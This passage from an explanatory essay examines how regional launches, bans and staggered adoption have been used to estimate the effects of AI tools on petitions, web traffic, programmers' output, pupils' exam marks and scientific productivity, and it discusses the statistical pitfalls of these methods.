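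The survey didn't ask about Facebook, so the researchers couldn't compare users with non-users, but they only needed to know whether a student's college had access yet. They combined every question about recent mental health into one index and compared how it changed at colleges that had just gained access with how it changed at other colleges. Facebook's arrival worsened the index by 0.085 standard deviations, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.15. On the PHQ-9 depression scale, this is equivalent to the number of students with depression rising from 25 to about 27 in every hundred.

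This estimate covers all students at a college, including those who never signed up but whose friends did. About 85% of students with access had a profile by September 2005, so dividing 0.085 by 0.85 gives a β + γ of 0.10 SD. The whole effect could not plausibly have fallen on the other 15%, because Braghieri and colleagues calculate that each of them would have had to get worse by 0.57 SD, which is several times larger than typical effects of this kind.

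A trial on individuals can help separate β from γ, because it measures β, while the college comparison measures β + γ. The college estimate for severe depression was 0.07 SD. An earlier experiment that paid people to deactivate their Facebook accounts found an effect of 0.09 SD on feeling depressed. The similar figures suggest that γ was small and that most of the harm came from students' own use. Braghieri and colleagues are cautious about this inference because the two studies covered different years and kinds of people. If researchers had both kinds of estimate for AI assistants, from the same population, they could subtract the trial estimate from the regional one to get the shared effect.

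Facebook didn't choose its colleges at random, because it had limited server capacity, wanted to seem exclusive, and wanted people to find friends they already knew. Selective colleges with richer students tended to get access first, and their students had worse mental health even before Facebook. Comparing changes in mental health rather than levels removes a fixed gap like this, but the estimate would be biased if mental health at those colleges was already getting worse faster. The researchers found no sign of that in the semesters before each launch, and when they allowed each group of colleges its own steady trend, the estimate fell only from 0.085 to 0.077. They also compared students at the same college in the same semester who had been exposed to Facebook for different lengths of time because they started college in different years. Longer exposure was also associated with worse mental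 health, and this comparison doesn't assume that different colleges share a trend.

The main weakness of this comparison is that it covers so little time. By the end of 2005 nearly every college had Facebook, so almost none were left to serve as a comparison. The most careful estimates stop two semesters after the launch, because later ones would have to use colleges that already had Facebook as the comparison, which introduces a bias explained in the next section. Braghieri and colleagues estimate that Facebook could account for about 24% of the rise in severe depression among students between 2000 and 2019, but only by assuming that its effect stayed the same throughout and did not accumulate. Their own results cast doubt on the second assumption, because the harm seemed to grow over the two semesters after the launch.

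### A writing tool that reached Australia late

Change.org is a website where anyone can start a petition. In 2023 the company added a tool, built on an OpenAI model, that drafts a petition from a short description of a cause. People in the United States, Britain and Canada got full access on 2 October, eleven weeks before people in Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) compared petitions from the four countries, with Australia as the comparison group.

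Median petition length rose by 54 words from a baseline of 110, and the reading level rose by one and a half school grades. Petitions also became more alike. The researchers turned each petition into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured the similarity of every pair from the same week and country. Average similarity rose by 0.056, or 23%. Homogeneity is a property of a group of texts, so measuring it this way requires a whole population of writers who all have access at once.

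The petitions didn't do any better. The share that received a comment within 30 days fell by 2.5 percentage points, though the interval runs from a fall of 6.4 to a rise of 1.3. Yet independent raters thought petitions written with access to the tool were better written and more persuasive on average. Competition may explain this. If readers have limited time for petitions, a well-written one may take attention from the others, and that advantage disappears once everyone's petition is well written. In the model, this would be a positive β and a negative γ that cancel out. A trial that gave the tool to a random tenth of petitioners might have shown a benefit. Corpus and colleagues did not run one, so this explanation is a guess, and it's also possible that readers don't care much about polish.

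These estimates are for the effect of access to the tool, rather than use of it. A classifier trained to recognise the tool's output suggested that the tool wrote over half of the petitions in countries with access, so use differed greatly between countries with and without it. But people in all four countries could also paste in a draft from ChatGPT. The comparison therefore measures the effect of building an assistant into a website when other assistants are already available. It can't measure the effect of ChatGPT's arrival on petitions, because ChatGPT became available in Australia too.

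For 26 weeks before the full launch, the company tested the tool on some users in the three countries. Corpus and colleagues don't know which users, so they sensibly left those weeks out. This leaves a half-year gap between their "before" and "after" periods, so Australia has to remain a good guide to the other countries for about nine months, not just eleven weeks. The countries did move together for 65 weeks before the test, and adding New Zealand and India as comparisons gave consistent results. The evidence is convincing for the change in the text, since it's hard to think of anything else that would make the median petition about 50% longer in three countries and not in a fourth. But ordinary drift could well explain a drop of 2.5 points in comments.

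### What AI summaries did to Wikipedia and Reddit

Google began testing AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, in the United States in March 2024. All American users had them by May. Google expanded them to six more countries in August and to more than 100 by the end of October, but began extending them to the European Union only in March 2025. Publishers feared that people who read a summary would no longer visit the pages it drew on.

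Wikipedia publishes its traffic by language rather than by country, so *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compares languages instead of regions. The April version compares 52,262 English articles with the same articles in Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese, up to the day before AI search summaries reached those languages' main countries. Traffic to the English articles fell by about 15% relative to the others.

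That figure depends heavily on a choice about arithmetic. The table gives average daily views per article, calculated from the paper's summary statistics.

| | Before | After | Change in views | Change in percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,458 | 1,216 | −242 | −16.6% |
| The four other languages together | 153 | 133 | −21 | −13.5% |

Subtracting views gives a loss of 221 a day, which is 15% of the English average. Comparing percentages gives a loss of only about 3.5%, a figure that Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan also reported, as a robustness check. Both calculations assume parallel trends, but the first assumes that without AI Overviews, English articles would have lost the same *number* of views as the others, while the second assumes they would have lost the same *proportion*. The researchers preferred the first partly because advertising income depends on the number of views.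 The second assumption is much easier to believe, because the average English article had more than nine times as many readers as the others, and a summer lull that takes 20 views from a small edition will take many more from a large one.

The October 2026 revision uses proportions, counts only visits from search engines, and compares English with German and French through December 2024. The estimated fall is now 5.45% against German and 4.82% against French. Against Japanese, over a shorter period ending in July, it is 16.5%, about three times as large, even though the articles are on the same subjects. In that comparison, search visits to the English articles fell by 15%, while visits to the Japanese versions rose slightly.

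Besides their access to AI Overviews, readers of different languages differ in their holidays, the news they follow and perhaps how quickly they took up ChatGPT. If European law delayed AI Overviews and also changed other parts of Google's results pages, the comparison with German and French would mix the effects of AI Overviews with those of the other changes. English Wikipedia has readers all over the world, but until August 2024 only those in the United States had AI Overviews, which would make the estimates too small.

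Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan tested how much unrelated drift their revised result could withstand. For German, it stays clearly below zero as long as the extra drift in each month after the launch is no more than 40% of the largest monthly drift before it. For French, the limit is 35%. They regard this as considerable robustness, since the drift could accumulate over eight months. A sceptic could answer that if the languages kept drifting apart as fast as in their worst month before the launch, even the direction of the effect would be in doubt.

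A randomised trial in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) provides a way to check. In January and February 2026, it recruited 1,065 Americans to install a browser extension for two weeks. For a random group, the extension removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up. On searches that would normally trigger a summary, people who saw it clicked on 0.38 ordinary results per search and people who didn't clicked on 0.61, so the summaries reduced clicks by 38%. On other searches, the two groups clicked about equally often. Both groups made about the same number of searches, and removing the summaries made no difference to how satisfied people were with searching.

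The trial leaves little doubt that the summaries reduce clicks, and it also helps estimate the size of the effect on Wikipedia. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite audits in which about 18% of searches produced a summary. If all searches are otherwise alike, losing 38% of clicks on 18% of searches is a loss of about 7%, and including English readers outside the United States would lower that figure. A fall of 5% is therefore believable, and a fall of 15% looks too large unless Wikipedia loses a much larger share of its clicks than other sites do. It might, because its articles answer the sort of factual question that a summary can settle. By the time of the trial, summaries appeared on about 42% of searches, so the loss today is probably greater than in 2024.

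The result for Reddit, a site made up of discussion communities, seems to point the other way. Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026), in *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*, found that AI Overviews increased daily comments by 12.0% and the number of people commenting by 12.4%. Google's rules allow AI Overviews to cite ordinary Reddit communities but not adult ones, although both appear in normal search results. They compared these two kinds of community, rather than regions, before and after the summaries spread beyond the United States in August 2024, using 105,012 communities in total.

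These findings can both be true. Someone who wants a date gets it from the summary, while someone who wants to know what it's like to live in Paris sees a Reddit thread cited and goes to read it. Zhang and colleagues found that the increase in comments was 2.3 times larger in communities based on opinions and experience than in factual ones. That extra gain largely disappeared after Google introduced AI Mode, which lets people ask the AI follow-up questions. A site could also easily get more comments even as its page views fall.

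The Reddit estimate is the less reliable of the two, though. It assumes that adult communities and all others would otherwise have grown at the same rate for a year after August 2024. A new age-verification law could reduce comments in adult communities alone and make the others appear to gain. American users had already had AI Overviews since May, so the "before" period includes some exposure. There is also no trial to compare the estimate with, since Agarwal and Sen measured clicks rather than comments.

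None of these comparisons would detect one of the more worrying possibilities, that AI summaries could make Wikipedia itself worse by driving away readers. Earlier research found that the size of Wikipedia's audience affects how willing people are to contribute. If the articles got worse, they would do so in every country, even for people who have never seen an AI Overview, so subtracting one region's results from another's would remove the effect.

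### Italy's month without ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT for people in Italy after the country's data protection authority objected to how the company handled personal data. It restored access on 28 April. As a natural experiment, the block had an advantage over a product launch because the privacy dispute was unrelated to how well Italians were working that spring.

Three analyses used the ban to study programmers on GitHub, a site that stores code and records the time of every public change to it. The economists Kreitmeir and Raschky published the first, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, in 2023 and replaced it in 2024 with a larger analysis, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*. The third and longest is *Beyond Code*, by Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025).

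| Analysis | Programmers | Comparison countries | Window | Overall result | Less experienced programmers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | over 8,000 | Austria, France | Two working days before and two after | Software releases down about 50% among people who listed an organisation; broader output unclear | No consistent pattern |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | over 36,000 | Austria, France, Spain | Four working days before and four after | No clear change in output | About 8% *more* likely to produce something on a given day |
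| Bonabi and colleagues | 88,022 | France, Portugal | Eight weeks before, four during, four after | Output down 6.4% | Output *down* 15.2% |

The 50% figure is the least informative. A release is a finished version of a program that people can download, and only 2.4% of these programmers made one on a given day. Kreitmeir and Raschky looked at four measures of activity in two groups of users. The only clear fall was in releases by people who listed an organisation, and it lasted two working days.

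The other two analyses disagree about whether beginners do better or worse without ChatGPT. Bonabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the length of the window, since four days may be too short to capture how software development works. That can't fully explain it, because their week-by-week results show output already down 8% in the first week of the ban, which includes the days on which Kreitmeir and Raschky found no overall change.

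Another possibility is that the two teams measured different things. Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly recorded whether a person did anything productive on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues counted how much they did. More beginners could have been active while producing less in total. But Kreitmeir and Raschky also tried counts and got broadly similar results. One team defined beginners as the newest half of accounts, and the other as the newest quarter. They also handled the approach of Easter differently, and France was the only comparison country they shared. The published results don't show which of these differences matters. The safest conclusion is that the ban's effect on programmers was small enough that reasonable choices in the analysis could change the direction of the estimate.

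The teams also disagree about which AI tools Italians could still use during the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky wrote in 2024 that Claude and Google's Bard remained accessible. But as Bonabi and colleagues point out, Bard reached the European Union in July 2023 and Claude reached Europe in May 2024, so neither was officially available during the ban. The teams agree that GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that completes code, kept working. If programmers had switched to it, output should have fallen less in the programming languages that Copilot supports. Output fell by 5.2% in those languages and by 8.5% in the others, which is consistent with switching, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Bonabi and colleagues treat the two figures as similar and conclude that there was no evidence of much switching.

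Some people got around the ban, for example by using a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a computer appear to be in another country. Italian guides to using VPNs appeared online straight away. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) found that searches about VPNs jumped on the first working day of the ban and faded over the next three. Use of the harder-to-block entry points to Tor, a network that hides a user's location, rose by about 9% that week.

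Bonabi and colleagues tried to deal with this by repeating their analysis on the first week alone, reasoning that few people would have had a VPN by then. The search data suggest otherwise. People were busy setting up VPNs that week, so some of the lost output may be time they spent on that. Kreitmeir and Raschky originally explained the fall in releases this way.

No one knows how many of these programmers used ChatGPT before the ban or how many continued during it, so the fall in average output can't be converted into a fall per user. Suppose that 40% had been using it. If all of them stopped, a 6.4% fall in average output means a 16% fall for each user. If half of them kept using it through a VPN, use fell by only 20 percentage points, and the same 6.4% means a 32% fall for each user who stopped. Circumvention makes a true effect look smaller, so finding no effect during a ban that many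 users evaded is weak evidence that there was none.

### One ban is one observation

All three Italian analyses calculate their margins of error as though chance variation came mainly from differences between individual programmers. With 88,022 programmers, those margins are narrow. But the ban happened only once, in one country, so the estimates could also reflect something else that happened in Italy at the same time. If Italian programmers had a slow April for another reason, perhaps a large employer's deadline or local holidays, thousands of them would be affected together, and adding more programmers would not average the effect away.

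Suppose, for illustration, that each country's coding activity typically strays 3% from its usual path in any given month, independently of other countries. The gap between Italy and the average of two other countries would then typically stray by 3% × √(1 + ½), or about 3.7%, however many programmers were in the data. A fall of 6.4% is less than twice that, so it would no longer count as clear evidence. The real variation might be 1% or 5%, and researchers would have to estimate it from past data before they could judge the 6.4% fall properly.

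Researchers can use a placebo test instead of relying on a formula. They pretend that each of the other countries had the ban, repeat the analysis for each, and see whether Italy's result stands out. The p-value is the proportion of countries, including Italy, with a result at least as extreme as Italy's, so the number of countries limits how small it can be. With Italy, Austria, France and Spain, it can't be lower than 1/4, or 0.25. With Italy, France and Portugal, the minimum is 0.33. In the Change.org comparison, three countries got the tool and Australia didn't. The test can treat any of the four as the one without it, so p again can't go below 0.25, however different Australia looks.

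With a single treated country, a p-value below the conventional 0.05 requires at least 21 countries. Fewer are needed when there are several countries on each side of the comparison. Adding New Zealand and India to the Change.org comparison gives 20 ways to choose three treated countries out of six, so the smallest possible p-value in a one-sided test is 0.05. Facebook's spread was much better in this respect, because the researchers had many colleges and calculated their margins of error by college rather than by student.

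Placebo dates can also help show how much GitHub activity in Italy normally varies. Kreitmeir and Raschky repeated their 2024 analysis as if the ban had started a week earlier, and again for the week before Good Friday in 2022. Neither test produced a result close to the real one. Two dates are too few to establish the normal variation, but GitHub's records go back years, and repeating the calculation for a hundred past weeks would give a fair idea of it. This would not rule out the possibility that something unusual besides the ban happened in Italy in April 2023.

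An effect can be real even when a placebo test gives a large p-value. Petitions became 49% longer within weeks of the launch, and the weekly figures before the test show no comparable change. A few regions are enough to detect an effect many times larger than the usual drift between them, but most of the harms that worry people are likely to be much smaller.

### Harms that show up within weeks

Regional differences in access to AI products have tended to be short. Australia waited eleven weeks, Italy's ban lasted four weeks, and Google brought AI Overviews to more than 100 countries about five months after the full American launch. The method therefore suits changes that happen quickly and leave daily or weekly records, such as changes in what people click on, how they write, how much code they produce and how often they post.

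Some changes in mood may be fast enough too. In the deactivation experiment by Zhao and colleagues, loneliness fell by 0.10 SD within two weeks. A ban like Italy's lasts long enough for such an effect to appear, and the result would include the shared effect. But surveys would need to measure loneliness every week or two, in Italy and many other countries, starting before the ban. An effect of 0.10 SD would also have to be distinguishable from other changes in a country's mood over a month.

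This comparison is much less suited to detecting a slow loss of skill. If assistants lowered pupils' maths scores by 0.2 SD over three years, at a steady rate, the loss after eleven weeks would be 0.2 × 11/156 = 0.014 SD, even if every pupil in one region used assistants and nobody in the other did. Detecting a change that small with 80% probability would take more than 600,000 test results, divided equally between the two regions and the two dates, and that ignores any drift between the regions. National exams usually take place once a year, so there might be no results from within those eleven weeks.

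A ban offers an unusual way to see whether assistants have weakened people's skills, because it makes everyone work unaided. If output falls below the level it would have been at had assistants never existed, people may have lost some ability as well as the help. Italy's ban came only four months after ChatGPT's release, so programmers had had little time to lose skills. Bonabi and colleagues found that beginners had not fully recovered four weeks after access returned, but interrupted projects could explain this as easily as weaker skills. A ban after several years of heavy use would be a better test, although by then people would also have taken on work they would never have attempted alone, and failing at that work wouldn't show that they had become less able.

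Some gaps in access last for years, which is what a study of skill would need. Kreitmeir and Raschky list China, Eritrea, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Saudi Arabia among the countries where ChatGPT was unavailable in 2024. But governments and companies created these gaps for political, legal and commercial reasons, and the countries differ from their neighbours in many other ways. China also has its own assistants, such as Doubao, so its people are still exposed to AI assistants. So much has happened in Russia since 2022 that it would be hard to defend an assumption of parallel trends with any other country.

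## Comparing people who started at different dates

People within a single country start using assistants at different times, which economists call staggered adoption. For example, one pupil might start in March and a classmate the following January. For ten months they sit the same exams under the same teachers, but only one of them uses an assistant. Staggered adoption gives researchers a comparison group without a ban or a delayed launch, and it can last for years, long enough for a slow loss of skill to show.

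This comparison also uses difference-in-differences, but the comparison group is people who have not yet started using an assistant, rather than people in an unaffected region. The method still assumes parallel trends, which is harder to defend here than for Italian programmers whose access a regulator cut off, because people choose when to start. Having many start dates instead of one also causes problems in the calculation.

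### When users end up in the comparison group

In an invented example, three equal groups of pupils take a test without AI help every term. Nothing else changes, and there is no shared effect. A pupil who uses an assistant scores 1 point lower in the first term of use than if they had never used one, 4 points lower in the second and 9 points lower in the third.

| | Term 1 | Term 2 | Term 3 | Term 4 |
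|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early (start in term 2) | 100 | 99 | 96 | 91 |
| Middle (start in term 3) | 100 | 100 | 99 | 96 |
| Late (start in term 4) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 |

The average effect over the six cells in which a group is using an assistant is −3.3 points. For years, researchers usually estimated this effect with a two-way fixed-effects regression, which fits a constant level for each person, a shift for each date that applies to everyone, and a single number for the effect of use. Here that number is +1.1, so the assistant looks helpful even though it lowers every user's score in every term.

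The error comes largely from term 4, when the Late group starts and loses 1 point. The regression estimates how Late would have changed without starting based partly on the Early group, because Early's status doesn't change that term. But Early's pupils are already users, and they lose another 5 points as the harm builds up. Compared with them, Late seems to have gained 4 points by starting.

Written out, the regression's answer is a weighted sum of the six true effects:

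- Early: 0.5 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−4) − 0.3 × (−9) = +1.8
- Middle: 0.4 × (−1) + 0 × (−4) = −0.4
- Late: 0.3 × (−1) = −0.3

The weights add up to 1, so if the effect were −1 from the first term onwards, the regression would correctly give −1. The regression becomes unreliable if the effect grows, as one would expect when people stop practising a skill, because the largest loss in the table then gets a negative weight and counts as a benefit. Even if the loss grew steadily, by one point a term, the regression would give −0.5 when the true average is −1.7.

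The economists Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna published a remedy in 2021. Their estimator works out a separate effect for each starting group at each date, and it never uses people who have already started as the comparison. For the group that started at date g, the effect at date t is

ATT(g, t) = (their change from g − 1 to t) − (the change over the same dates among people without an assistant).

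ATT stands for "average treatment effect on the treated", meaning the average effect on the people who did start. In the example, the Late group can serve as the comparison through term 3. Early's effect is then correctly estimated as −1 in term 2 and −4 in term 3, and Middle's as −1 in term 3. Researchers can average these estimates by time since starting, or overall, with weights that are never negative.

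In term 4 everyone has an assistant, so there is no comparison group. The estimator can't produce an estimate for that term, so it misses the 9-point loss, the largest in the table. The ordinary regression is worse because it still produces an estimate for the whole period.

Comparing Early with Late in term 4 is still informative. The 8-point gap is the difference between the effects of three terms of use and one, so adding the 1 point that the other groups lost in their first term gives the correct loss of 9 points. But this assumes that people who start later lose as much in their first term as those who started earlier, and assistants change a lot in a few years. Comparing users with a group that never starts avoids this assumption, as long as such people exist and remain comparable with everyone else.

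### Thirty months of exams in a Chinese county

*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) is the largest application of this method to AI so far. It followed 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12, about 90% of those enrolled in secondary school in a county of more than a million people in central China. In late June 2025 the local education bureau asked the pupils when they had first used generative AI. The bureau also supplied their marks in monthly closed-book exams, their weekly homework marks, and the times at which they opened and submitted each assignment.

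The share of pupils who had started using AI assistants rose from nearly zero in autumn 2022 to about 80% in June 2025. It rose fastest after September 2024 and January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released new models. Doubao and DeepSeek were among the most popular assistants. The data span 30 months, but the bureau had marks only from each pupil's current school, so only the 8,466 pupils in grades 9 and 12 have marks for the whole period. The others have marks for one or two years.

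Strömberg and colleagues used the Callaway and Sant'Anna estimator to compare pupils who had started using AI with pupils who said they had never used it. They rescaled the marks so that pupils not using AI averaged 100, and the percentages below refer to that average.

| Outcome | Pupils | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Homework marks | 6–10 months after starting | +18% (1.9 SD) |
| Time per assignment | 6–10 months after starting | −19 minutes, from 64 |
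| Monthly exams | 6–10 months after starting | −20% (1.4 SD) |
| High-school entrance exam | All users | −7% |
| High-school entrance exam | Started two or more years before | −24% (1.5 SD) |
| College entrance exam | All users | −7% |
| College entrance exam | Started two or more years before | −18% (1.3 SD) |

The fall in monthly exam marks built up over about six months and then levelled off. Entrance exam marks fell more slowly because those exams cover several years of material, much of which a recent user had learned before starting. In the press, Riley (2026), in *The Penalty Students Pay for Using AI*, describes the 24% and 18% falls as declines in "overall student performance", but they apply only to pupils who had used AI the longest, and few pupils had started by mid-2023.

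The researchers also ran the ordinary two-way regression, and the comparison shows how much the choice of method matters with real data. Averaged over all months of use, the regression estimated a 10.4% loss in monthly exams, compared with 13.5% from the newer estimator, and a 7.3% gain in homework marks, compared with 11.2%. The older method got the direction of both effects right but would have missed nearly a quarter of the exam loss.

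The homework records suggest how pupils fell behind. After more than five months of AI use, 81% of users were finishing assignments in under 50 minutes, faster than almost any non-user. These users got high homework marks and very low exam marks, as one would expect if the assistant was doing the work. Users who took 50 to 65 minutes did about as well in exams as non-users who took equally long. As Strömberg and colleagues acknowledge, this doesn't prove that spending longer on homework would help the faster users, because pupils choose how long to spend. Pupils who reported less than an hour of AI use a week lost 5%, while those who reported five hours or more lost 30%.

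### What the checks rule out

Before the future users started using AI, their exam marks and those of never-users differed by about 0.2%, and the two groups' marks moved together for the ten months before each start date. The groups also had similar family incomes, home areas and parental jobs. This is good evidence against the simplest objection, that weaker pupils were the ones who took up AI.

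Teachers write and mark the monthly exams, so they might have changed the exams as more of their pupils used AI. To test this, the researchers looked at exams that the county set for all schools, in which everyone in a grade answered the same questions. The loss on those exams was about 23%.

In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, Gabriel Demombynes raises the possibility that a sudden misfortune could both lead a pupil to use AI and lower their marks. In parts of China, many parents leave their children behind to work elsewhere, and those children's marks drop sharply. If some of them started using AI when their parents left, the study's estimate of AI's effect would include the effect of the parents' absence.

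Strömberg and colleagues reply that marks almost never fall this far among pupils who don't use AI. They report in the text that only five such pupils dropped by more than 20% over six months, while the note to the corresponding chart gives only 4 of 212,370 observations with a fall of 12% or more. The two counts can't both be right if they describe the same data, but either would make such falls extremely rare. The most persuasive evidence comes from 2022 and 2023, when most pupils whose parents left would still have been non-users, so any large falls should have shown up among them.

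Smaller shocks could still explain part of the estimate. If one in ten users started after a misfortune that lowered their marks by 10%, those misfortunes would account for 1 of the 20 points. Demombynes, too, thinks such shocks probably play a very minor role.

The rarity of large falls is a little surprising. If changes in marks follow a bell curve, 4 in 212,370 implies a standard deviation of only about 3 points, which is small for teenagers sitting new exams every month. Averaging seven to nine subjects removes a lot of the luck, but it would help to know whether marks are this steady in other counties. Henkel (2026) points out in *Does AI help with homework but harm exam performance?* that the paper gives little information about the quality of the exams.

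### Dates from memory, and pupils who never started

Each pupil's start date comes from a single survey, which some pupils answered more than two years after they started. Teachers told pupils to look up when they had registered with each app, but nobody checked whether they did. Strömberg and colleagues argue that the likely errors would not distort the results much. If pupils gave dates that were too late, their marks would start falling before the reported date, but the marks don't show this. If pupils gave dates that were too early, for instance because they registered months before using the app seriously, the effect would seem to build up slowly but would reach the same size.

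This defence is more convincing for recent starters than for the earliest ones. The study includes pupils who said they started in September or October 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November. Pupils who had used AI for five months by early 2023 had lost about 25% by the study's estimates, more than later users with the same experience. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that the loss has since shrunk because pupils or teachers adapted. But it's hard to see which assistant the early starters could have used for homework that winter. ChatGPT was blocked in mainland China, although some pupils reached it through a VPN, and Doubao did not launch until August 2023. Some of these pupils may have misremembered when they started, or counted an older homework app as AI.

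The same doubt applies to the 24% and 18% falls in entrance exam results, because every pupil behind those figures reported starting by June 2023. Pupils also sit each entrance exam only once, so the researchers had to use an earlier monthly exam as the "before" mark and could not properly check prior trends. A simpler regression gave losses of 23% and 14% for the pupils who had used AI longest, so the college exam result depends noticeably on the method. The 7% average comes from many more pupils, and from exams that outside experts wrote and then marked without knowing whose work they were marking.

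Pupils' marks could also have affected when they remembered starting to use AI. They answered the survey after seeing most of their results, and someone whose marks collapsed in the autumn may date their AI use to the autumn for that reason. This would make the break look sharper than it was, but it could not create the collapse, which is in the school records.

The comparison group is the one in five pupils who said they had never used AI by June 2025, when it was free and most of their classmates had it. They resemble the other pupils on everything the bureau recorded, but it did not record whether pupils had strict parents, disliked shortcuts or lacked a phone. The phone matters most, because a pupil who gets one gains Doubao, games and short videos in the same week, and a study of start dates can't separate their effects. Games would not raise homework marks by 18%, so AI must be part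 of the explanation, but games could still account for some of the fall in exam marks.

Comparing users with pupils who had *not yet* started would reduce the dependence on this unusual fifth. Strömberg and colleagues report that comparison, and its results and margins of error match the original to two decimal places for all three main outcomes. With so many pupils moving between the two comparison groups, the results should differ at least slightly, so the table may contain the same calculation twice.

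Some students who said they had never used AI were probably hiding their use, since the survey came through their teachers. That would make the estimated harm too small, but there can't have been many of them. If 30% of the group had secretly used AI and lost 20%, the group's average would have dropped by 6%, but it stayed close to 100.

### Is a loss of 1.4 standard deviations believable?

A loss of 1.4 SD would take a pupil from the middle of the year group to below about 92% of it. Very few things in schools have effects that large. Demombynes compares the loss with the 0.31 SD gain in learning from a well-regarded trial of AI tutoring in Nigeria.

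The loss looks large partly because it is measured in standard deviations of average marks. Marks averaged over seven to nine subjects vary less between pupils than marks in one subject, so the same loss equals more standard deviations. In maths alone, pupils lost 22%, or 0.84 SD.

Strömberg and colleagues note that their result is close to the 17% loss in the Turkish maths trial, but the two are similar only as percentages. Average marks in the Turkish trial were low, so its loss was only about 0.2 standard deviations. In standard deviations, the Chinese loss in maths is about four times as large. Months of skipped homework could plausibly do more damage than one session, but the Turkish trial doesn't confirm the size of the Chinese estimate. Contractor and Reyes found a gain, though their students had no homework to give an AI.

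The pattern across subjects is harder to explain. Pupils most often reported using AI for maths (66%) and English (55%), and 30% to 40% reported using it for each of the other subjects. Yet the largest losses, averaging 27%, were in social sciences such as politics and geography, while English marks fell by 17%. Since 80% of pupils used AI, at most about half of those users used it for politics. If they were the only ones whose politics marks fell, they would have had to lose more than half of their marks on average.

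Therefore, either AI use harmed pupils in subjects where they weren't using it, or something else, such as a new phone, lowered their marks in every subject. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that pupils who outsource homework may absorb less in later lessons and lose the capacity for sustained effort. They also calculate that the time saved on homework was only 5% or 6% of weekly study time, which looks small beside a 20% fall in marks. They respond that homework is a form of self-testing, one of the most effective ways to learn, and that pupils probably outsourced other tasks too.

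Students began finishing homework faster, getting higher homework marks and getting lower exam marks at about the same time, which is good evidence for the direction of the effect. Its size is much less certain. Nobody has yet found a comparable loss in another school system with records this detailed.

### What the county average should have done

A loss this large among 80% of pupils should be visible in the average for the whole county. Strömberg and colleagues multiplied the average loss per user by the share of pupils using AI, which implied a fall in monthly exam marks of 3.4% by June 2024 and 9.9% by June 2025. Dividing 9.9% by 0.8 gives a loss of about 12% per user, less than the full 20% because many had started only recently. If all of them eventually lost 20%, the county average would fall by 16%.

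The implied fall in the county's 2025 entrance exam results is smaller, at about 5.5%. About 78% of the pupils who sat the exams were users, and users lost 7% on average.

The study doesn't give the county's raw averages for each year, so nobody can compare these predictions with what happened. Its summary figures can't confirm the predictions either, because the researchers scaled the marks so that non-users averaged 100. AI users contributed 33% of the observations and had an average loss of 13.5%, which predicts a 4.5% fall in the overall average, to 95.5. Monthly exam marks did average 95.5 over the whole period, but the scaling would produce a figure close to this whatever happened to the county's raw marks.

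Raw marks from the monthly exams would also be inconclusive, because teachers could have made the papers easier. The entrance exams would be more useful because every pupil in the province sits the same papers. If AI use harmed learning, a county with heavy use should have fallen behind counties with less.

The researchers offer reasons why nobody raised the alarm. School administrators would have seen only a modest fall until the final year. Teachers usually see a pupil's marks in one subject, where drops of 20% occur in roughly 4% of observations even among non-users. Pupils and parents see all the marks but may not connect a gradual decline with AI. These reasons make sense for families and teachers, but they are less convincing for an education bureau that saw a drop of nearly 10% in a year when it was also surveying its pupils about AI.

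### When the outcome sets the start date

Researchers usually can't ask people when they started using AI, so they try to infer it from what people produce. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues did this for scientists in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (*Science*, 2026). They ran a detector over the abstracts of preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review, and counted each author as adopting AI in the month of their first abstract flagged as AI-assisted. After that month, authors' output rose by 23.7% to 89.3%, depending on their field and background.

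Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, showed that this dating rule produces a gain even when AI has no effect. Suppose the detector flags each paper with probability p. The chance of at least one flag in a month with n papers is

q(n) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 20%, a month with one paper has a 20% chance of a flag and a month with three papers has a 49% chance, so first flags tend to fall in busy months. The months before the first flag contain no flagged papers by definition, which makes them more likely to be quiet months. Months after the first flag are not restricted in this way.

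For a scientist who writes one paper a month on average, with papers arriving at random, the formulas in the comment give these averages:

| Month | Papers, if p = 20% |
|---|---|
| Just before the first flag | 0.80 |
| Month of the first flag | 1.90 |
| Any later month | 1.00 |

Output seems to rise by 25%, from 0.80 to 1.00, although nothing about the scientist has changed. In general, the false gain is p/(1 − p), so it grows as the detector flags more papers. A perfect detector would not remove it, because p would then be the true share of papers written with AI, and output would still be unusually low in the months before the first such paper.

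In their comment, Renault and colleagues test this explanation on real preprints. They first reproduced the original analysis as closely as they could, then replaced the AI detector with rules that can't detect AI use. Next, they applied the detector to a period before ChatGPT existed. The percentages below are converted from their average estimates.

| What set the "adoption" date | Apparent rise in output |
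|---|---|
| AI detector | 43% |
| The word "data", "paper" or "find" in the abstract | 45% |
| Flags assigned at random | 35% |
| AI detector, applied to 2020–2022 | 12% |

Scientists' productivity appears to rise about as much when they "adopt" the word "data" as when they adopt AI. The rise before ChatGPT is smaller, as the formula predicts, because the detector flagged fewer papers in those years. When papers were flagged at random, the rise also grew with the share flagged, from about 17% at a tenth of papers to about 55% at three-tenths.

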